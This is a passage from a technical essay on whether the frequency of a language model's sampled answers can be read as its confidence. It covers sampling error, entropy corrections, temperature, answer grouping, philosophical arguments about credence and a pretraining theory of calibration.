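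For a 5% chance of error, N is about 22 when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, and about 1,800 when they are 0.40 and 0.35. Following the rule ensures, up to that chance of error, that the vote finds the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong.

### Answers that the sample missed

Entropy computed from observed shares is biased in the other direction and tends to be too low. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) notes this, citing work from 1955. Some of the bias comes from answers that the model could give but did not give in the sample. McCabe and Huang (2026) point out in *SENECA* that missing answers also inflate the shares of the observed ones, because those shares have to add up to 1.

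The simplest correction, Miller–Madow, adds (m − 1)/(2n) to the entropy in nats, where m is the number of answers with non-zero probability. *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) gives the formula and warns that a small sample may miss some of these answers. For the three answers observed in the example, the correction is 2/40 = 0.05 nats, which raises the entropy from 0.80 to 0.85.

A more elaborate correction uses methods from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see. The Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of unseen answers is the number of answers that appeared exactly once, divided by n. It is 0 for the 14/4/2 split. If the last two samples had disagreed with each other, giving 14/4/1/1, it would be 2/20, or 10%. The Chao–Shen estimator reduces the observed shares by this proportion and gives extra weight to rare answers. It raises the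 entropy from 0.80 to 0.84 for the 14/4/2 split and from 0.87 to 1.07 for the 14/4/1/1 split, so a single changed answer can move the corrected estimate a lot.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the problem for five instruction-tuned models on four sets of questions, using ten samples per question, a common choice. In every case the plain count had the largest squared error, the Chao–Shen correction reduced it, and their own refinement, which also uses entailment probabilities to estimate the number of possible meanings, reduced it further. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04 for the plain count and between 0.69 and 0.83 for their refinement. The plain count's error was only 0.09 for one model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several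 facts.

The true entropy is unknown in these experiments, so McCabe and colleagues used likelihood-weighted entropy from 100 samples as the reference. That reference is also an estimate, and it measures a slightly different quantity, so I trust the direction of the bias more than its exact size. No correction removes the bias for every distribution, and corrected estimates with little bias can vary widely from sample to sample. The problem is much smaller for four-option questions, because sampling can miss at most three answers.

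### What the count is an estimate of

The frequency of an answer fixed in advance is an unbiased estimate of its policy probability. That says nothing about whether the answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the expected squared error of a frequency f into two parts:

E[(f − y)²] = p(1 − p)/n + (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second term reflects the gap between the policy probability and y, which more samples do not reduce. For p = 0.7 and n = 20, the first term is 0.01, while the second is 0.09 if the answer is correct and 0.49 if it is wrong.

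The sampling term can't exceed 0.25/n, which is 0.05 with five samples and 0.0125 with twenty. This helps explain why Lyu and colleagues found that Brier scores usually level off after 15 to 20 samples. Even when the Brier score has leveled off across a dataset, the frequency on any one question may still be imprecise, as the width of the Wilson interval shows.

There are also two kinds of accuracy to compare a frequency with. For a given question, the accuracy of a single sampled answer is the policy probability of the correct answer, while the accuracy of the most common answer is either 0 or 1. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) target single-answer accuracy. They estimate it from twenty samples per question and note that it depends on the decoding settings.

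The accuracy of a single sample can differ greatly from that of the majority vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that is right 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are scattered. If seven wrong answers have a probability of 10% each, the correct answer wins the vote almost every time, given enough samples. The top answer's frequency is then about 30%. This matches the average accuracy of single samples, but it is far too low as a credence in a sampled answer that is also the top answer, because the top answer is nearly always right on questions of this kind. If instead one wrong answer has a probability of 60% and the correct one 40%, a single sample is right 40% of the time and the vote is nearly always wrong.

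On any question, the top-answer frequency is at least as high as the share of correct samples, because the correct answer's share can't exceed the largest share. Comparing their averages over a dataset will therefore make the top-answer frequency look overconfident unless the top answer is right on every question. The accuracy of the most common answer is a fairer target for the top-answer frequency. For a credence in a single sampled answer, the appropriate measure is that answer's frequency, whether or not it is the most common.

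How well answer frequency appears to predict correctness also depends on how correctness is measured. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, with 50 samples for each question. For the small model GPT-4.1 nano on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, the top-answer frequency had a rank correlation of 0.12 with the share of correct samples, which was not clearly different from zero. Its correlation with whether the majority answer was right was 0.21, which was weak but clearly positive.

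Some studies use a third target without drawing attention to it. Farquhar and colleagues computed entropy from samples at temperature 1 but judged the accuracy of a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1. Their AUROC therefore measures how well disagreement among the temperature 1 samples predicts errors in the temperature 0.1 answer. This is a sensible test if users will see the low-temperature answer, but it doesn't test whether frequencies at temperature 1 are calibrated.

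### Temperature and truncated sampling

Temperature changes the distribution the model samples from. At each step, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, lower values concentrate it and higher values flatten it (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). If one token has probability 0.7 and the only alternative has 0.3, the first token's probability rises to 0.84 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.60 at T = 2.

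Because this happens at every token, the probabilities of final answers don't follow the same formula, and the most common answer can change. Suppose a model starts a problem with one of three methods, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first method leads to 7 and the other two lead to 12. At T = 1, the answer 12 has a policy probability of 0.60. This falls to 0.53 at T = 0.5 and 0.39 at T = 0.25. As T approaches 0, the model always picks the first method and answers 7.

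*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured effect of temperature on answer frequency. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events answered each of 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The average top-answer frequency fell from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest, while accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. The model's apparent overconfidence therefore depended on the temperature over most of that range, even though its accuracy barely changed.

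On other questions temperature matters much less. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to name a single best album. The leading answer's share was 0.90 at T = 0.8, 0.88 at T = 1.3 and 0.82 at T = 2.0, and the model only ever named two albums. So no general rule converts a frequency at one temperature to a frequency at another.

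Setting the temperature to 0 should make every run identical, so the top-answer frequency becomes 1 and the calibration error equals the error rate. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which tested models that judge other models' answers, accordingly found that calibration was worst at temperature 0 and, for most models, best at around 0.7. Runs can still differ at temperature 0. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a Llama model acting as an agent at that setting produced an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences in five runs, while Claude and Gemini models produced 1.0. Small numerical differences between runs are one possible cause.

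The best temperature for discrimination need not be the best for calibration. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC at 0.5, because lower temperatures gave too little variety and higher ones gave too many bad answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to sampling details, and Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the majority vote held up across a range of settings. These results are compatible with the forecasting experiment, since the frequencies can change a lot without changing the ranking of questions or the winner of the vote.

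Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and top-k sampling keeps the k most likely. If one possible next token has probability 0.95 and another has 0.05, a top-p setting of 0.9 removes the second. An answer that can only be reached through the second token then has a policy probability of 0 and will never appear, however many traces are sampled. The natural settings for measuring the distribution the model learned are temperature 1 and no exclusions.

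Sampling settings vary a good deal between papers. Lyu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.4, Wang and colleagues sampled PaLM-540B at 0.7 with a top-k of 40, and Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) is a good model for reporting because it gives the number of samples (32), temperature (0.6), top-p (0.95), maximum length (32,768 tokens) and the tool used to extract the answers.

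### Lost runs, grouping errors and the number of options

Some runs reach the token limit before they answer, and others end in a format that the extraction program can't read. Suppose 60 of 100 runs answer B, 20 answer C and 20 reach the limit without answering. Dropping the unfinished runs gives B a frequency of 0.75, while keeping them in the denominator gives 0.60. If they would all have answered B, its frequency without the limit would have been 0.80.

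Dropping failures is harmless only if they are a random subset, which is unlikely when the cause is a token limit. The limit cuts off long traces, and in Mallappa's experiments the shorter traces for a problem were more often right. The failure rate can also change with the settings under study. In the forecasting experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, the share of runs with a readable answer fell from 100% to 92% as the temperature rose. Missing data can also distort a comparison between methods. In Ding's study, the program could read a stated confidence for only 39 of 50 GPQA questions, and these were an easier subset, so the results for stated confidence were not directly comparable with those for top-answer frequency on all 50.

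Errors in grouping answers can change the estimate just as much. Exact string matching treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers, so grouping mathematical answers often requires a program that checks whether two expressions are equal. For names and phrases, Sarfati and colleagues used another language model as a judge, since string rules can miss matches (such as "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation") and create false ones.

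Even a good judge has to decide how much detail matters. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when a television service launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Their method put these answers in separate groups, although they were compatible, and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation. If the 14 matching answers in the worked example were split 8/6 between two such groups, the top-answer frequency would drop from 0.70 to 0.40 and the entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.28 nats. Grouping too loosely merges answers that differ and makes the model look more certain.

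The order of the samples can also affect how they are grouped. To save computation, the usual algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. This works if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. But entailment classifiers make mistakes, and a vague answer may match two precise ones that don't match each other.

The lowest possible top-answer frequency depends on the number of available answers. With four options it is 0.25, but in small samples even random guessing gives a much higher average. A model that guesses uniformly at random among four options will have an average top-answer frequency of 0.42 in ten samples. If it guesses among the integers from 0 to 999, the range of answers in the AIME mathematics competition, the average is about 0.10. A frequency of 0.4 in ten samples is therefore strong evidence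 of a preference on AIME, but about what guessing would produce on a four-option test. On multiple-choice tests, part of an apparent preference may be for a position in the list, as Ding found on GPQA by shuffling the options. Reshuffling the options for each sample and counting answers by content rather than letter averages out this effect.

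## Conceptual arguments for and against treating a frequency of answers as a credence

If a model answers "B" in 70 of 100 runs, its policy probability for B is roughly 0.7, give or take the sampling error. It is a separate claim that the model is 70% confident in B, and another again that answers like this are right 70% of the time. Write f for the observed frequency, p for the policy probability, c for the model's credence (supposing it has one) and A for the accuracy of answers with that frequency. The gap between frequency and accuracy then splits into three:

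f − A = (f − p) + (p − c) + (c − A)

The gap f − p is sampling error, which is a statistical problem. The gap p − c raises a question of interpretation, namely whether the chance that a model gives an answer matches its degree of belief in that answer. The gap c − A concerns calibration, or how well the model's beliefs fit the world.

More samples bring the observed frequency f closer to the underlying probability p, and an answer key gives the accuracy A. But an answer key gives no information about the credence c, so a test against correct answers can't separate the frequency's error as an estimate of credence from the credence's own calibration error. If answers with a frequency of 0.9 are right 60% of the time, the model may have a credence of 0.6, which the frequency exaggerates, or it may have a credence of 0.9 and be overconfident. Even if answers with a frequency of 0.7 are right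 70% of the time, the credence could be 0.5, with the frequency overstating it by 0.2 and the model underconfident by the same amount.

These arguments don't matter for many purposes. Someone who only wants to know how often to trust an answer can estimate accuracy directly from frequency, without knowing the credence c. The arguments matter more to someone who wants to know whether a model is honest about its confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that many researchers who measure confidence are interested in honesty, and that some of them note that a model could produce calibrated numbers just by imitating a calibrated person.

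### The case for the reading

Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, treated a degree of belief as a causal disposition that shows in a person's willingness to act or to accept a bet. A policy probability is also a disposition, because the network's weights, the prompt and the sampling settings fix its value whether or not anyone samples from the model.

A policy probability is also graded in principle, but in practice the values can cluster near 0 and 1. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports sampling Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, ten times on each of 2,000 questions. The model was right every time on 48.2% of the questions, wrong every time on 36.5%, and right only some of the time on the remaining 15% or so. Its wrong answers may have varied between samples, though, so the frequencies of individual answers could fall between the extremes more often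 than its accuracy did.

The frequencies of competing answers add up to one, as credences should. Ramsey argued that someone whose partial beliefs break the laws of probability is open to a "book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A model asked for its confidence in separate conversations might well give answer B 0.7 and answer C 0.6, even though they can't both be right. Answer frequencies can't be inconsistent in this way. But the frequencies of a roulette wheel's outcomes also add up to one, so this property is weak evidence of belief.

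The last argument is that frequencies can guide decisions. For example, a program can sample 100 traces, give the most frequent answer if its frequency exceeds 0.9, and otherwise ask a human. However, the program uses the frequency here, and no single run of the model has access to the other 99. The dispositions Ramsey describes, by contrast, belong to the agent who bets.

An agent with a credence of 0.7 in B could give the same answer frequencies as a model that reasons afresh in each run and becomes nearly certain of B in 70% of runs and of C in the rest, but the two would bet differently. Suppose a bet pays $1 if B is right and costs $4 if it is wrong, so it is worth taking only with a credence above 0.8. The agent refuses it every time, while the model takes it in 70% of runs. The philosopher Bruno de Finetti defined a degree of belief as the rate at which a person would bet. That definition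 has trouble with people whose bets change over time, and it has the same trouble with this model, whose bets change from run to run.

### Cases in which frequency and credence come apart

An agent asked to call a fair coin before each toss may always say "heads", out of habit or because it has no reason to switch. It then answers "heads" with frequency 1, although its credence in heads is 0.5.

Suppose a faulty calculator returns 54 for 7 × 8 in 10% of runs and 56 in the rest. The frequency of 56 is 0.9, but no single run shows any uncertainty, and the 0.9 measures the calculator's reliability. The reasoning models that Yaldiz and colleagues tested seem somewhat similar, because they gave their answer tokens a probability near 1 in almost every run, though those tokens may only be copying the trace's conclusion.

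Answer frequencies also depend on the sampling temperature. Setting it to 0 pushes every frequency to 0 or 1 but leaves the weights unchanged. Keeling and Street argue that if a model has credences, the weights presumably encode them, so a setting that the user chooses shouldn't be able to change them. They raise the same objection about top-p and top-k sampling.

Finally, suppose an agent earns a dollar for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and its credences in three answers are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If it always gives its best guess, it earns 40 cents per question on average. If it gives each answer with a frequency equal to its credence, it earns 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or about 34 cents. So a sensible agent gives the top answer every time, even though its credence in that answer is only 0.40. RLVR rewards answers in the same way, which makes this the most worrying case for reasoning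 models.

No single correction could fix all these cases, because the errors go in different directions. The coin caller, the paid agent and the model at temperature 0 have frequencies more extreme than their credences, while the calculator's 0.9 is less extreme than the certainty of each run.

Keeling and Street respond to the temperature problem by arguing that temperature 1 with no tokens excluded is not arbitrary, because pretraining normally adjusts a model's token probabilities at that temperature by correcting its predictions. They still see no positive reason to think that a credence would show up in the distribution of answers, even at those settings. Their defence of temperature 1 also relies on token probabilities being predictions. If later training rewards correct answers instead, the probabilities no longer have to be estimates of anything, even if that training still uses temperature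 1.

### People who match probabilities

Humans don't always behave like the paid agent. In a standard psychology experiment, people repeatedly guess which of two lights will flash next. If the left light flashes 70% of the time, the best strategy is to guess left every time, which is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess left on about 70% of trials, which is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. This behavior, called probability matching, costs the guesser money, but it makes the frequency of guesses a good estimate of what the person has learned about the lights.

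Sampling accounts of human judgement hold that people draw a few mental samples of what might happen and act on those, rather than calculating with a complete set of probabilities. A person who believes to degree 0.7 that "left" is correct and acts on one sample will choose left 70% of the time. Someone with the same belief who goes with the majority of three samples will choose left 78% of the time, and with five samples 84%. The choice frequency therefore depends on the number of samples as well as the degree of belief. Something similar could happen in a language model if a long trace tries a problem several ways and then settles on the most common answer.

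*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this literature to probabilities that language models give when asked for them. These broke the rules of probability theory, in a pattern that the paper argues is closer to the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgement from 2020, than to a rival account. In the Bayesian Sampler, a person draws N mental samples, finds that an event happens in S of them, and judges its probability to be

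(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β reflects a prior expectation that pulls judgements towards one half. With β = 1, someone who sees the event in all of five samples reports 6/7, or 0.86, and not 1. On this account the raw sample frequency is what the person has to go on, and the reported judgement is a more cautious version of it.

The analogy gives only limited support for treating frequencies as beliefs. Sampling accounts of human judgment assume that people have graded beliefs and draw samples from them, which provides the mechanism that Keeling and Street find missing in language models. A similar pattern of errors in the numbers a model states is weak evidence that its answers come from the same process.

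### Belief as a role, and frequency as evidence of belief

A functionalist holds that something is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. If a model's policy probability responds to evidence, fits with the model's other beliefs and combines with its goals to produce choices, a functionalist may accept it as a credence, even though it shows up only across runs. The coin caller's frequency doesn't play this role, because it stays at 1 whatever odds are offered, so a functionalist would not count it as a credence. Whether a policy probability is a credence is therefore largely an empirical question, which seems to me the right way to treat it.

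A weaker reply is that frequency can be evidence of credence without being identical to it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) works out what this requires in a very general model of nearly rational choice. In the model, the chance that an agent takes an action depends on its beliefs, how much it values the possible outcomes, and the noise in its choices. When there are only two possible states of the world, a higher credence in one of them must shift choices towards actions that have better outcomes in that state. The size of the shift depends on the agent's values and the noise, so we can't infer the credence from a choice frequency alone.

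Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, fit a specific version of this relationship. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts that asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. They then checked whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers to prompts they had held back. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation amounts to

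odds of choosing yes = e^α × (odds of the believed event)^β

If α = 0 and β = 1, the choice frequency equals the credence, as in probability matching. With β = 4 and α still 0, a credence of 0.55 produces a frequency of 0.69, and a credence of 0.7 produces 0.97. Credences of 0.8 and 0.9 produce 0.996 and 0.9998, and in 20 samples both would nearly always give 20 out of 20. Frequencies can therefore rank beliefs correctly while exaggerating their strength, but sampling noise can hide the order of the highest credences.

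For the most capable models, the inferred belief predicted held-out responses well, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a generalised form of AUROC. Weak models' choice frequencies rose slowly and noisily with the inferred belief, while strong models' came closer to a sharp threshold, as they would with a large β. These results are decent evidence that capable models have something belief-like, but also a reason to doubt that their choice frequencies equal it. The models were making decisions such as whether to test a patient, so the steepness may differ when they choose which answer to give.

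Another question is whether the credence belongs to the model's weights or to the particular run. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, begin reasoning about each case in five different ways, then asked for a probability several times from each beginning. Differences between the beginnings accounted for about half the variation within a case. They would have made no difference if the weights alone fixed the belief, and would have accounted for nearly all the variation if each run were like the faulty calculator.

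A model may well hold moderate credences that differ between runs. Suppose each run gives whichever of two answers it finds more likely, and 70 runs end with a credence of 0.6 in B while 30 end with a credence of 0.4. B's frequency is then 0.70, but the average credence in B is 0.54.

### Tests that don't need an answer key

If answer frequencies are credences, they should obey rules that don't depend on which answers are correct. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules formally. Some changes to a question should leave the model's output unchanged, and others should change it in a corresponding way. Testing either kind of rule means comparing the model's outputs with each other, often without needing the correct answers. The table shows the results to expect from four such tests if a frequency of 0.7 for answer B were a credence.

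| Test | What to sample | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Is the answer B?" and "Is the answer something other than B?" | "Yes" in 70% and 30% of runs |
| Rewording | The same question in other words | B in 70% of runs each time |
| Evidence | The question plus a fact that is three times as likely if B is wrong | B in 44% of runs, by Bayes' theorem |
| Bets | Bets on B at various odds | Accepts bets that need a credence below 0.7 and refuses the others |

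The tests require many runs because of sampling noise. With 20 runs each on a question and its negation, the two answer frequencies of a perfectly coherent model with a policy probability of 0.7 would sum to a total that differs from 1 by about 0.12 on average. Reducing that difference to 0.02 takes about 670 runs on each.

A model can be calibrated over many cases and still give 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation in one of them. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether such probabilities add up to 1, using 480 pairs of statements and negations. They recorded the probability of "yes" as the first token from Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning switched off. For a one-word answer, this is close to the policy probability at temperature 1, so the results are relevant to answer frequencies even though they didn't sample any answers. The sum of the two probabilities differed from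 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 pairs the model leaned towards "no" on both the statement and its negation. Its stated confidence was more coherent, with a difference of 0.122.

Reasoning might improve coherence, but longer reasoning doesn't obviously help. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires an event's probability to equal its average probability across the possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models. Persistent incoherence was unrelated to the length of the reasoning, but it tended to indicate a wrong judgement. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, but that beliefs collected in separate conversations often broke basic rules of probability. The result for separate conversations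 is the relevant one here, because each independent sample is a separate conversation.

In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), the probabilities that most models gave to a set of options correlated weakly between paraphrases of the same question. The average correlation was below 0.2 in every model except Qwen 7B, a base model with a correlation above 0.7. One could average the frequencies over many wordings, but Keeling and Street say this would need a separate argument for why the average should reveal a credence.

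In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 factual questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in 30 out of 30 samples, and added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 33.8%. They conclude that a model can give the same answer in every sample even when its belief is brittle.

The drop alone doesn't prove that the frequencies weren't credences. Thirty out of thirty is compatible with a policy probability of about 0.9, and a rational agent with a credence of 0.9 should fall to 0.5 on evidence that is nine times as likely if its answer is wrong as if it is right. Several peers who all disagree might be evidence of that strength. Xu and colleagues make a better argument with a follow-up test in which they also asked the model about related facts. In the reasoning version of the model, misleading peers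 reduced accuracy by 22.6% on questions where its knowledge of the related facts was patchy and by 11.3% where it was solid. The model had answered all of these questions consistently beforehand, so its answer frequency on the original question did not distinguish the two groups. Xu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7, which probably made some answers look firmer than they would have at temperature 1.

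Testing whether an update is exactly the right size is harder. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes a coefficient that measures how closely changes in a model's probabilities follow the theorem. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) notes that a change in belief is hard to distinguish from an artefact of sampling using samples alone, and uses the model's own probabilities instead. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models that answered without reasoning did not update accurately even in a simple setting with a known correct result.

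The evidence on how models bet mostly concerns stated confidence and token probabilities. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for their confidence in future events and then had them bet at the odds of a real forecasting site. Each model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it in a majority of cases. Moving its belief part of the way towards the market's, as a model might reasonably do after seeing the odds, would not change which side it favoured. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models with useful stated confidence kept answering when heavy penalties for errors made it better to abstain.

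Yamin and colleagues tested whether models' decisions revealed anything about a patient's diagnosis that their stated probabilities did not. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decisions did, though usually not much in the strongest models. The test works with any measure of belief, so researchers could apply it to answer frequencies. Even if the decisions added nothing to the frequencies, that would show only that the model behaves like some nearly rational agent whose beliefs match those frequencies.

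The closest Pal and colleagues came to testing betting odds with sampled answers was to test whether models stand by an answer when a user says it is wrong. The three open models they tested, which answered directly, were moderately more likely to stand by answers with higher frequencies. A credence should have this effect, but this is a much looser requirement than betting at the right odds.

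## Theory and tests of calibration from pretraining

Even if an answer frequency is not strictly a credence, it could still match the model's accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when this should happen in base models. Pretraining only penalises a model for giving low probability to the next token of existing text, and does not check the frequencies of its sampled answers against the truth. The paper explains how this training could still produce calibrated answer frequencies as a by-product. Its theory also predicts where calibration may fail, in particular when a model reasons before it answers.

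### From outputs to answers

The theory starts with a function, B, which takes a question and a complete output and assigns the output to one of finitely many groups. B can group by meaning, as in the calculation of semantic entropy, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group and "Rome" into another. It can also group outputs by length or language, because the theorems hold for any choice of B.

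The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs. When outputs are grouped by meaning, this sum is an answer's policy probability at temperature 1. The network and B together therefore form an ordinary classifier, like one that labels a photo "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" with 0.2. The classifier's prediction is the most probable group, and its confidence is that group's probability, which the top-answer frequency estimates.

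A model is B-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence level v that occurs, its top answer is right on a fraction v of the questions with that confidence. An answer is right if it matches the one in the reference text. This is ordinary calibration applied to the top answer, and it places no condition on less likely answers.

### Why miscalibration costs log loss

Pretraining minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on some set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Someone could lower the model's loss without teaching it any facts. On each of these questions, they would multiply the probability of every output that expresses the top answer by 9/14, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The top answer's probability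 would then be 0.6. The change affects only the split between the top answer and everything else, so two wordings of the top answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", would keep their relative probabilities.

More generally, suppose we multiply the top group's probability by e^τ on all questions with confidence v, and then rescale. The average log loss on those questions changes by

ΔL = ln(1 − v + v·e^τ) − τ·A(v)

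The first term comes from the rescaling, and the second from the questions on which the top answer is right. For small τ, the change in loss is approximately τ × (v − A(v)). A slightly negative τ therefore lowers the loss if confidence exceeds accuracy, and a slightly positive τ lowers it if accuracy exceeds confidence. If the two are equal, no value of τ helps, because the change in loss is convex in τ and has its minimum at τ = 0. In the example, the best choice is τ = ln(9/14) ≈ −0.44, which lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per question.

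Nakkiran and colleagues' central theorem is that a model is B-confidence-calibrated exactly when reweighting its most probable group by a factor that depends only on that group's probability cannot lower its log loss. They prove this for every model, grouping function and set of questions.

They also prove an approximate version, which matters more in practice because no real model is perfectly calibrated. For log loss, it implies that if reweighting could lower the loss by at most G nats per question, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is at most √(G/2). If G is 0.005, the gap is at most 0.05. In the example, reweighting could lower the loss by 0.023 nats, so the gap is at most 0.11, and the actual gap is 0.10.

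### What is proved and what is conjectured

By the theorem, whether a model is calibrated depends on whether pretraining finds these reductions in loss. That in turn depends on two further steps, both of which Nakkiran and colleagues have only partly proved.

One step is the assumption that pretraining leaves no easy improvements unused. Błasiok and colleagues proved something similar for an idealised case: if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments would barely improve the best fit among somewhat larger networks. Real training doesn't guarantee the best fit, but there is also a practical argument for the assumption. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often keep training for accuracy even as the loss gets worse, and some of those classifiers are badly overconfident. I find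 the assumption plausible, although a reduction of 0.023 nats is small compared with the total loss on even a short text.

The other step is that the reweighting has to be easy to learn. A language model can't directly turn down the probability of "Paris" as a final answer, because it writes one token at a time. It has to adjust its token probabilities from the first token onwards. Nakkiran and colleagues work out the adjustment exactly: the probability of each candidate token is multiplied by

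1 + (e^τ − 1)·g

and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Here g is the probability that the output will end in the top group if that token comes next.

In the example, e^τ is 9/14, or about 0.64. If the output starts with "Paris", it is certain to end in the top group, so g is 1 and the multiplier is 0.64. If it starts with "Rome", g is 0 and the multiplier is 1. If it starts with "It's", the answer is still open, so g stays at 0.7 and the multiplier is 0.75. After rescaling, "It's" is as likely as before, "Paris" is less likely and "Rome" is more likely.

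A theorem shows that a small circuit added to the network could make this adjustment if it had access to the confidence v and to the value of g at each step. The theorem does not show that training would find such a circuit.

Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that a base model will be calibrated over answers if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. This condition doesn't depend on which answer is right, so researchers can check it without an answer key and use the result to predict whether the model will be calibrated.

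This condition also bears on the objection that an answer frequency is a property of a hundred runs, and no single run has access to the others. If a model can predict its own answer distribution from the question, information about the frequency is available within each run before the answer begins. That makes the frequency more like a credence than the output of a faulty calculator, which carries no such information. However, a model that could easily learn to predict the frequency may not already use that information.

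The argument does not extend to the full distribution of answers. Calibrating every answer's probability at once would require a far larger family of reweightings, too large to learn efficiently from samples. The theory therefore gives no reason to trust, for example, a frequency of 0.2 for the second most common answer.

### Why a reasoning trace breaks the condition

A model can probably estimate in advance how likely it is to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. On a hard mathematics problem, to adjust the probability that its trace ends in the answer 12, the model would need to predict whether opening with "Let x be the number of apples" makes 12 more likely than opening with "First, add the totals". It usually can't predict this until it has done much of the working. The mechanism therefore fails on the problems where reasoning is useful, because a model that could predict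 the final answer from the question alone would have little need for a trace.

A related result suggests that the need for foresight is fairly general. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies a different property, whether the entropy of a model's generated text equals its log loss on real text. It proves that adjusting the token probabilities can make the two equal, but the proof assumes access to a predictor of the entropy of the rest of the output.

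The more reasoning changes the answer, the more badly it should break the condition. Sarfati and colleagues forced a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model to answer before reasoning, and on 67% of test questions the forced answer matched its most common answer after reasoning. Matching the top answer is easier than predicting the whole distribution, and this model had been trained further after pretraining, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to it. Still, a trace doesn't always make the final answer hard to predict.

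When the condition fails, the theory gives no reason to expect calibration, but it doesn't rule it out or predict the direction of any miscalibration. The same is true of training on rewards, which falls outside the theorem because it no longer minimises log loss.

### The tests

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions with open-ended answers:

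- GSM8K, the grade-school word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, general trivia
- SimpleQA, factual questions chosen because GPT models found them hard

Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a reasoning trace followed by an answer. They used the reasoning style only for mathematics. For every question they sampled 50 outputs at temperature 1, extracted the answers, and compared the frequency of the most common answer with whether it was correct. A program extracted most of the mathematical answers, and Qwen3-14B shortened and grouped the others. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) that averages over neighbouring confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins.

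Nearly all the base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics. Full sentences allow many more ways to word an answer, but this made little difference, as the theory predicts. Model size also made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that the calibration of letter probabilities improves with size.

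The appendix gives calibration errors for individual models. These are for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Model | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, phrase | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
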